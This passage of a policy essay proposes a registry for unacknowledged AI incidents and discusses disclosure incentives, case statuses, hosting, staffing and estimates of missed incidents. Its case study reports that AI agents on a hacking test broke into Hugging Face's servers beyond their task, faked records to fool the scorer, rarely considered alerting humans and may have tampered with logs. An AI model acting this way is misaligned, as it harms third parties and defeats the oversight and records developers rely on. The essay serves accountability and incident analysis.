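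Under the first three exceptions, the registry withholds details but still publishes the case on time. A notice that "a public health website in Europe" lost data to an unidentified method would frustrate most readers, but it would record that the developer had not responded. Delaying the whole entry makes sense only if any entry would lead attackers to the weakness. That might be true of a very small organisation with an unusual system, but CERT/CC's experience suggests that even then the delay should have a limit. Attackers can find a weakness on their own, and an organisation that expects no publicity may never repair it.

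The developer and the registry will sometimes disagree about what is dangerous. A developer knows its own systems best, but it benefits from secrecy, so an independent security specialist should decide after hearing from both.

### Whether naming companies discourages candour

The most serious objection to the registry is that it might lead companies to publish less information voluntarily. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst sceptical of AI regulation, makes a similar argument about government reporting rules in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. He warns that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information of little use, and that incident reports could lead to litigation. He would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

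Recent events give companies some reason to worry. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications became the first case for a White House task force that threatened the whole industry. The Philadelphia police also criticised the company for taking so long over the false tip. The criticism was fair, but a manager at a rival might conclude that Anthropic would have been better off not looking.

In an ordinary incident database, the 19 cases on OpenAI's page would make the company look much worse than a competitor that had published none. The registry's rules should limit this effect, because it would list only incidents that developers have not acknowledged. None of the 19 cases would count against OpenAI, as long as each is specific enough to match to an event. A developer can prevent a case from ever being listed by confirming it within 45 days.

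This incentive works only for incidents that outsiders have already noticed. If nobody outside the company knows about an event, saying nothing keeps the company off the list just as well, and disclosing it may prompt volunteers to look for more, as happened after the wiki story. The registry can do little to change that. Encouraging companies to disclose hidden incidents would require some protection from legal consequences, which only a government can offer.

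Such protections are called safe harbours. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, the space agency. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. Pilots find it easier to confide in NASA because it has no power to punish them, but the promise protects them only because the regulator honours it.

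GovAI recommends testing safe harbours for candid, early reports on AI incidents. In the Bloomberg Government article, a representative of the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, responds to Thierer that a properly designed reporting system reduces the risk of litigation, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. A prompt report would be good evidence of that, but it would help a company much less if it revealed that engineers had ignored warnings for months.

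A 2015 US law gives companies a limited safe harbour for cybersecurity. It protects them from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing technical information about threats with the government or each other. The law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Before an earlier expiry date, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) told clients that losing these protections could materially change the risks of disclosure. A registry might count as a private organisation that companies can share this information with. But the law covers signs of cyber threats and defences against them, and a statement that "this was our agent" may be neither.

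The administration wants to extend protection of this kind. In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other providers of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). By December a presidential memorandum was in preparation, according to 정's *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (2026), a South Korean news report that cites Bloomberg. The memorandum would tell agencies to review their policies so that people and companies who voluntarily report a weakness or an incident to the government face less legal risk, even when no law requires them to disclose the incident. Agencies would have 12 months to act. Companies would still be responsible for cleaning up after an incident and preventing it from happening again.

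That last condition is sensible. A safe harbour should protect the act of reporting without excusing the incident, so a website owner whose data an agent destroyed could still claim compensation. It should not protect a company that has deleted its logs, or one that reports only after a newspaper or registry has found the evidence. The planned memorandum is limited for the registry's purposes because it would reward reports to the government. A developer could tell an agency everything, receive the protection and still leave the affected party and the public without an answer. Lawmakers could close this gap by protecting only companies that also tell the affected party and, once it is safe, publish a short account.

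Until then, the registry itself can promise only to keep a developer's private correspondence confidential unless a court orders otherwise, and to state in every entry that acknowledging an incident is not an admission of legal fault. A developer's lawyers will know that a court could disagree with that statement.

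## Deciding when a case is closed

The Working Group tries only to find out where each missing person is or what happened to them. Its role ends once it has an answer.

An AI incident raises several questions, and the answers may come from different people at different times. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 breach of its systems, and OpenAI named its own models as the attackers five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The full explanation took another five weeks, and parts of it are still unchecked.

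### A status for each question

The registry could track five questions separately.

| Question | What would settle it | Who can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | A record that the developer does not control | The affected party |
| Whose model did it? | A match between that record and the developer's logs | The affected party and the developer together |
| Who was affected? | A full list, with everyone on it informed | Each party for itself, but only someone with the developer's logs for the whole list |
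| Why did the model act that way? | A specific account that fits the transcripts and the model's training | A reviewer with access to both |
| Has the developer fixed the cause? | A description of the changes and a test of whether they work | A reviewer with access to the new system |

Each question would have one of five statuses:

- *Open.* Nobody has given an adequate answer.
- *Answered.* The developer has given a specific answer, but nobody independent has checked it.
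- *Checked.* Someone independent has compared the answer with the evidence and agrees with it.
- *Disputed.* Someone has raised a reasonable objection.
- *No longer resolvable.* The records or the model needed to answer the question no longer exist.

A public acknowledgement covers only the first two questions. That is enough to keep the incident off the public list, but the case should stay open in a separate follow-up record that would not count towards the developer's total. A company could then remove its name from the list with a short statement, but it would still face the remaining questions.

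### What OpenAI established about the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day as a 91-page outside analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's report explains how the company recognised its own agents. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, and had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

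Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the research model carried out most of the activity. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account at an unnamed storage service and took over someone else's application on Modal, a cloud provider. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

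OpenAI's explanation of the cause has three main parts:

1. *Impossible tasks.* The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from that group.
2. *Persistence.* The research model's training had encouraged it to keep working on hard problems, and OpenAI gave some agents very large budgets. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings.
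3. *Messages from other agents.* These drew agents away from their own tasks and into the attack.

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting results in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run.

The report lists many changes, including tighter network controls and automated monitoring of what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Some other changes were still in development, and a review of how the company responds to incidents during training was unfinished.

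### What METR could examine

OpenAI had invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the two organisations agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, cooperation between agents, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

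OpenAI also chose the date range. The team eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the research model.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

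Within these limits, METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of commands, all apparently small trials of a technique for deceiving the test's automated scorer.

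The scope left out several matters that a registry would want to settle:

- whether the agents had attacked other targets for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face, and how far the break-in had gone
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were adequate

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not check that either. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR did not notice the agents lying, but could not rule it out.

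### The status of the breach

On the evidence of the two reports, the registry could have filled in the table like this at the end of August.

| Question | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Checked | Hugging Face and OpenAI each had records of it |
| Whose model did it? | Checked | The companies' records matched, and METR traced the attack to the same two models |
| Who was affected? | Answered | OpenAI described the other parties, but METR could not look for everyone affected |
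| Why did the models act that way? | Disputed | METR agreed that impossible tasks contributed, but the reports differ on what the agents wanted, and METR could not study the training |
| Has OpenAI fixed the cause? | Answered | OpenAI described its changes, but METR could not assess them |

OpenAI and METR disagree about the motive for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, while METR concludes that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Both motives may have played a part, but they suggest different fixes. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to trick the scorer.

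OpenAI's and METR's accounts also differ on the logs. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two may be describing different logs. The registry should ask whether they are, because much of OpenAI's repair plan depends on monitoring what agents do, which requires accurate records.

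### Who contests the answer

Three kinds of reviewer could each do part of the family's job of checking an answer.

*An affected party* can check the answer against its own records. Hugging Face did this well and could confirm which of its servers the agents had reached, but it could not tell whether OpenAI's account of the training was right. It may also have been reluctant to dispute that account. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. That is probably true, but an affected party on good terms with the developer may not spend months questioning its explanation.

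A reviewer with access to the logs can test the explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks such a reviewer needs to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or test environments, interview staff, and search the training data. OpenAI provided transcripts and interviews. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that while editing its report it considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. It stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's terms and asked for editorial independence and the kind of access that US plane crash investigators have.

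*An adversarial panel* would need no access. It could consist of three specialists who had not worked on the case. One would argue that the developer's answer was wrong or incomplete, another would defend it, and the third would decide. The panel could have found both discrepancies above by comparing two public documents, but it could not have resolved them without the developer's help. Also, a specialist whose job is to object can always find another gap.

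The panel would need a test, like the Working Group's, for what counts as a reasonable objection. Casar told OpenAI that its response to his questions was insufficient, partly because it had not released the logs. The panel should move a question from "answered" to "disputed" if evidence contradicts the answer, but not merely because the developer withheld logs, since that does not suggest the answer is false.

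The affected party and whoever found the incident could have 90 days to comment on the developer's answer. The Working Group gives families six months, but METR needed only four weeks to investigate a very complicated incident, though with far more help than a wiki owner would have. A panel should then examine serious cases. For a less serious case, such as 30 edits to a chemistry wiki, one staff member who did not build the case would be enough. Only the developer can give a reviewer access to its logs, so the registry should record whether it offered access.

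### Why a late answer may be impossible

As OHCHR explains, the 1992 Declaration requires states to treat an enforced disappearance as a continuing offence. Under the 2006 Convention, the time limit for prosecuting an enforced disappearance starts only when the disappearance ends. This makes sense because after 40 years a grave may still be there and a retired soldier may decide to talk.

An AI incident is usually over within days, and the evidence can disappear soon afterwards. Even in the Hugging Face case, with a cooperative developer and investigators on site within weeks, some of it was missing:

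- *Gaps in the transcripts.* Some agents' working environments had reset themselves, which erased recent activity. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.
- *Possible tampering.* OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered much, but could not be sure.
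- *An earlier message board.* OpenAI told METR that it had erased the messages on an older board by switching to a new server on 6 July. OpenAI's own report states that it preserved the old server's storage. If so, copies of the messages may survive, but METR did not see them.
- *The model.* OpenAI stopped using the research model, encrypted it and locked it away. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR could not test how the model behaved in similar situations.

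On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), which led the group, says fifteen states took part. Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena that defines the incident partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). A registry should likewise save a dated copy of every public statement a developer makes, since a company can easily edit a web page.

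The registry's own request to preserve records should specify at least the following:

1. Transcripts, including the model's reasoning and the commands it ran.
2. The agents' instructions and the settings of the test or product.
3. Network logs, and anything the agents wrote to shared storage.
4. A copy of each model involved.
5. Internal alerts about the incident, and the decisions that staff took in response.

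The fourth item is the most sensitive because a thief could do great damage with a dangerous model. The developer could keep it in restricted storage, as OpenAI did, as long as investigators could later run supervised tests on it. Transcripts of customers' conversations raise privacy problems, so the request should cover only the accounts and dates in question.

A letter cannot save records that the developer has already deleted. Anthropic detected the false murder tip more than two months after the event, and one of its break-ins about seven months after. A developer that kept transcripts for only 30 days would have found neither. GovAI proposes that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. Regulators would also need to set a minimum retention period, and a year would have covered both cases. Some developers will object to the cost of storage, but they could reduce it by keeping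 full transcripts only for agents that can act on outside systems.

### Rules for closing a case

The Working Group's rules for ending a case deal with a single question, whereas the registry has to combine five answers. It could close a case when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone independent has checked that the event happened and whose model was responsible, or nobody has reasonably contested the developer's answers.
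2. The developer has told every affected party that it can identify.
3. The developer has given specific answers about the cause and the repair.
4. The 90 days have passed, and no reasonable objection remains. If nobody has replied, a person who did not build the case has read the answers and found them adequate.

A developer can meet the third condition without knowing the cause if it says so and describes what it examined and what it did to limit the risk. An independent check of the repair would be ideal, but the condition does not require one because that would keep nearly every case open until developers gave reviewers access. The closed entry should show which answers nobody has checked.

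If the evidence clears the developer, the keeper should close the case against it immediately and move the event to the file of unexplained activity.

Under these rules, the Hugging Face case would have stayed open in August. OpenAI could have closed it by explaining the two discrepancies, confirming that it had told the other affected parties, and reporting when it had finished the repairs. The official inquiries have continued, but the registry would not have to wait for them, because prosecutors want to know whether OpenAI broke the law, which a registry does not decide. California opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware has also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

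### Reopening a case

Those inquiries may still produce facts that change an answer. For example, METR worked with about 285 transcripts during the first two visits of its investigation, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. METR learned that agents had successfully faked some records only on the third visit, when it had a larger set. A registry that had closed the case after the second visit would have had to correct its entry.

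The registry could adapt the Working Group's grounds for reopening a case and add one of its own, the last on this list:

- The developer's answer concerned a different event.
- New records show that an important part of the answer was wrong or missing.
- The affected party or the finder never received the answer.
- The same behaviour happens again after the developer has reported fixing its cause.

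The keeper should reopen only the question the new evidence affects. For instance, if a subpoena revealed that OpenAI had never made a promised repair, nobody would need to establish again whose agents attacked Hugging Face. The case should return to the public list only if the new evidence undermines the acknowledgement itself. A newly discovered victim should get a separate case.

### When nobody can find the answer

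The Working Group has no category for a case that nobody can solve, and it would be cruel to tell a family that its search is over. An AI incident registry can be more practical. It should mark a question as no longer resolvable if the developer states in writing which records are missing, when they disappeared and why, and if the registry's keeper has tried to get them from other possible holders, such as a cloud provider or another affected party. Someone who did not build the case should also have to agree.

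A company could benefit from this status by deleting evidence, so the reason for the loss matters. If routine deletion removed the logs before the registry's first letter arrived, the entry should say so without assigning blame. If the developer deleted them after the letter arrived, the entry should give the dates of the letter and the deletion, and the incident should stay on the public list indefinitely if it remains unacknowledged. The missing evidence does not prove in either case that the developer's model was responsible.

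A case with one unresolvable question can still close if its other questions meet the conditions for closure. The keeper should still save the file, because engineers sometimes find an old backup that could help answer the open question.

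## Who could run the registry and how large it would be

The Working Group's place in the UN gives its members legal immunity, standing with governments and a budget, though an unreliable one. An AI registry would have to find a host that could offer similar advantages or operate without them.

### Five possible hosts

The last column of the table covers two groups that are hard to question: Chinese developers, and developers of open-weight models.

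| Host | Independence from developers | Legal protection | Technical skill | Access to records | Money | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | High, but states may shield their own companies | Strong | It would have to hire specialists | None | Unreliable | Best for China |
| National agency | Depends on the government | Strong at home | High in a few countries | Some, by law or agreement | Steady until policy changes | Weak abroad |
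| Evaluator such as METR | Disputed | Weak | High | Best, on the developer's terms | Good at present | Can test open models without permission |
| University | Fairly high if it refuses company money | Moderate | Varies | None | Grants that run out | Depends on foreign partners |
| Existing incident database | High | Weak | Good at cataloguing, less so at forensics | None | Enough for cataloguing | Wherever the press reports |

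A registry that could question only American companies would miss much of the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, March 2025) listed eight developers as examples of companies with frontier models, and three of them were Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. China's government answers many of the Working Group's letters, and a Chinese company might find it easier to reply to the UN than to an American charity. But states would have to agree to create a UN mandate, and the two with the most to lose are the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, summarises research and does not take up individual cases.

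A national agency could start sooner. The UK AI Security Institute has the skills and has already published unflattering findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In New York, the RAISE Act created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to Matias and Zhang. Such an office can demand some of the answers that a private registry could merely request, but only about incidents that meet the legal definition. A government may also not want to publicise a weakness in its own systems when it is the affected party, as the US government was with the visa forms.

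A university has lawyers and some experience of handling confidential material, but many universities take grants from AI companies and send graduates to work at them. Matias and Zhang, whose memo comes from a research lab at Cornell, want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators, which could also protect a registry's researchers if lawmakers drafted them broadly.

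An existing database has an archive, a numbering system and people who submit reports. But it works mainly from published reports, so it would need investigators and a lawyer to run the registry, and its staff would have to get used to arguing with companies.

None of these hosts could do much about open-weight models. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Developers often cannot observe what open-weight models do, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover everyone who helps to deploy a model. The registry might therefore write to a hosting company or to whoever ran the agent. Evaluators can also test the model itself. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that METR ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models without the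 companies' involvement. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they cannot identify who ran a copy on a particular day.

### How developers admit outside evaluators

Evaluators are the only hosts on the list with regular access to developers' records, and in late 2026 two developers began letting them work on site. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its reports. The company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

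A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. The terms of two of the four agreements are public in some detail. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's statements about its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

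| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What OpenAI can ask to redact | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
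| What the evaluator cannot publish | What employees say, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

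Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this was much less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the wiki incident, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to reach a conclusion on its main questions.

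Even generous access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR states that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the spring, by contrast, four companies had taken part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR found that, except where the report noted it, their redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

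### Whether an evaluator could list its own host

An incident that a developer has not acknowledged is almost always non-public. A developer with the right to redact non-public information could therefore remove an entire registry entry, at least if the evaluator learned of the incident from the developer's records.

Transluce's terms are also a problem. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar attack in OpenAI's transcripts, it could describe the attack in the unredacted report that goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it apparently could not publish the finding. The committee might then make OpenAI tell the victim, but the registry is meant for cases in which nobody tells the victim.

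Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that embedded evaluators should report incidents as part of their job. The proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), leaves open whether the public would see those reports. Gyges doubts that METR could hold Anthropic to account, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

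METR does have safeguards. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Its candour about Anthropic's redactions suggests that it is willing to embarrass a company that gives it access. But a registry would accuse named companies of failing to answer, so it needs a stricter rule than a research organisation. It should pay the normal price for the AI tools it uses for searches, and nobody who owns shares in a developer or has a close relationship with someone there should work on its cases.

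Suppose a website owner brings METR a case against Anthropic that rests entirely on the site's own logs. The logs contain nothing confidential to Anthropic, so METR could probably list the case. But if it did, Anthropic might suspect that METR had used confidential transcripts to confirm it. If METR decided the evidence was too weak, the website owner might suspect METR of protecting its access to Anthropic. METR's staff might even know from the transcripts whether the incident happened but be unable to say so.

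The registry and the evaluator should be separate organisations. An evaluator with access could still compare a developer's answer with the logs, and the registry could then mark the answer as checked. In that case, the entry should state who chose the evaluator and what the developer redacted.

The best host for the registry is probably a small nonprofit with no other business, which might begin inside a university so that it could use the university's lawyers. It would have no access to developers' records, so developers couldn't pressure it by threatening to withdraw access. It would need good computer security, because it might hold the names of employees who had spoken to it in confidence. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

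### How long the list would grow

The host's costs would depend on how many cases stayed open. A case is open until the keeper closes it, whether it is on the public list or in follow-up. In this example, with invented figures, the registry admits 48 cases a year and resolves 30 percent of its open cases each year.

The list grows until the registry resolves as many cases in a year as it admits:

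*Open cases in the long run = cases admitted per year ÷ share resolved per year = 48 ÷ 0.30 = 160*

The list stops growing at 160 open cases, because 30 percent of 160 is 48, the number of new cases each year. The Working Group resolves cases far more slowly. It clarified 233 in the year to May 2025, about 0.47 percent of its outstanding cases. At that rate, the registry's list would stop growing at a little over 10,000 open cases.

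| Time since the registry opened | Open cases if it resolves 30% a year | Open cases if it resolves 0.47% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48 | 48 |
| 5 years | 133 | 238 |
| 10 years | 155 | 470 |
| Long run | 160 | About 10,000 |

The ten-year figure is more useful than the figure of 10,000, which is not a forecast, since the list would take about 150 years to get even halfway there. After ten years, the registry would have admitted 480 cases and 470 of them would still be open, so most of its records would be letters that developers had not answered. A registry would have more recent cases than the Working Group, but they could go unresolved in the same way if developers stopped replying.

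To estimate staffing, again with invented figures, suppose the registry receives 200 reports a year and spends half a day screening each one. It spends six days preparing each of the 48 cases it admits, and a day and a half a year following up each open case. With 160 open cases, the work would take 628 days a year, or about three full-time people. With 470 open cases, the registry would need five people, and the additional two would spend all their time following up old cases.

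This leaves no room for a deep investigation. METR's study of Anthropic, which included about 15 interviews and a review of internal data, took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That study covered a much broader subject than a single incident, so it is only a rough guide, but the same effort per case would require about 30 people for all 48 cases, or two or three for only the four most serious.

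A staff of five or six would therefore be enough for a modest registry. If each person cost $250,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the registry would spend about $1.4 million a year, excluding legal insurance. Donors have supported larger projects. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents.

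Real cases would arrive unevenly rather than at a steady four a month. If the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified had all gone to the registry first, it would have received more than two years' worth of cases at once. The keeper could save some of the work by combining letters and reminders.

The keeper also has to choose which cases to handle first. Ongoing harm should have priority, followed by cases in which evidence may soon disappear. An old break-in can wait a month if the developer has promised to keep the logs, but a smaller incident may need attention within a week if its logs are about to be routinely deleted.

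The registry could shorten the list by admitting fewer cases or by resolving them faster. The list would settle at 80 if the registry admitted 24 cases a year instead of 48, or if it still admitted 48 but resolved 60 percent of the list each year. Resolving cases faster would give twice as many people an answer. A keeper under pressure will be tempted to reject difficult reports, so the registry should publish how many it rejects and why.

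### Estimating how many incidents the registry misses

A short list could mean that there are few unacknowledged incidents or that the registry is bad at finding them. Human rights statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate how many people died in a conflict. They compare different organisations' lists and count how many victims appear on more than one. If the lists share few names, many victims are probably missing from all of them.

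Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used this method for the conflict of 1980 to 2000. Organisations had recorded roughly 24,000 people by name as killed or disappeared. In 2003 the commission estimated the total at about 69,000.

The simplest version needs only two lists. Suppose volunteers have found 40 AI incidents, the registry has found 25, and 10 appear on both lists.

1. The registry found 10 of the volunteers' 40 incidents, or a quarter.
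2. If it finds a quarter of all incidents, then its 25 are a quarter of the total.
3. The estimated total is 4 × 25 = 100. The general formula is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the overlap: 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100.
4. The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents, so about 45 are on neither.

With such short lists, a few matches change the estimate a lot. It would be 125 with 8 matches and 83 with 12. The registry should publish a range, and only after it has found more than a handful of matches.

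The second step assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. This will often be wrong. If the volunteers and the registry follow the same reporters, they will find the same incidents. Suppose this raises the overlap from 10 to 20. The estimate falls to 50, and since the two lists now contain 45 different incidents, this implies that they have missed only five, even though both have missed everything the reporters missed. Comparing two databases that rely on the news would have this problem.

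Researchers looking for a new discovery may also skip incidents that someone else has already published, which reduces the overlap between lists and makes the estimate too high. The registry's public list would be an extreme case. It leaves out every incident that a developer has acknowledged, so it should have no overlap with the developers' own disclosures, and the formula would divide by zero. To estimate the registry's coverage, the keeper needs a private record of every incident it has found, including those that developers later acknowledged.

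Anonymous disclosures cause further errors. If OpenAI describes an incident at an unnamed government website, the keeper may not recognise it as one already in the registry's files, and each missed match inflates the estimate. Inconsistent counting can also cause errors, because a volunteer may count 20 visa applications separately while the registry counts them as one case.

With three or more lists, but not with two, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. The results still depend on the model. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the Peruvian data and estimated about 48,000 deaths and disappearances, far below the commission's figure. The number of AI incidents would be harder to estimate, because two people may describe the same agent's activity in completely different terms, whereas a name and a village identify a victim fairly well.

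Outside lists, however many there are, cannot count incidents that no outsider can see, such as a training failure that the developer quietly repairs. The estimate of 100 in the example therefore covers only incidents that could have appeared on at least one list. A registry that listed all 100 might still cover only a small part of the incidents inside the companies.

Embedded evaluators could help to measure that part. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during internal use. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, for failures that the company's monitors may have missed.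 If Apollo and METR could publish even a count of what they found, readers would have some idea of how much a public registry leaves out.

### Signs that the registry is failing

The number of open cases is a poor measure of success because it rises with better searching and falls with better answers. The keeper should instead report how many affected parties received an answer, how long the answers took, and how many incidents developers first learned about from the registry's letters.

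- *Only one company is on the list.* That company may really be the worst at acknowledging incidents. But a search based on the traces of OpenAI's agents, like the volunteers' in 2026, will not find anyone else's. The keeper should check whether reports about other developers are arriving and failing the evidence test, or not arriving at all. It could then search for the traces of other companies' models, including Chinese ones.
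- *Few developers reply.* The keeper should publish reply rates for each developer and separate a confirmation of receipt from a real answer. If most companies ignore the letters, they may be going to the wrong people or asking for too much. If companies reply only after a journalist calls, the registry's letters are making little difference.
- *The registry learns of its cases only from the press.* By the time a newspaper has published a story, the developer has usually had a chance to comment, and the registry has little to add beyond following up. At least some cases should come from website owners, researchers or the registry's own searches before anyone has written about them.

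Any of these could happen in the first year, when few people would know about the registry. If all three continued for several years despite changes to its methods, the keeper should consider handing its files to an incident database and closing. Leaving the list online after its staff have stopped sending letters would be unfair to the companies on it, because a developer that wanted to answer would have nobody to write to.
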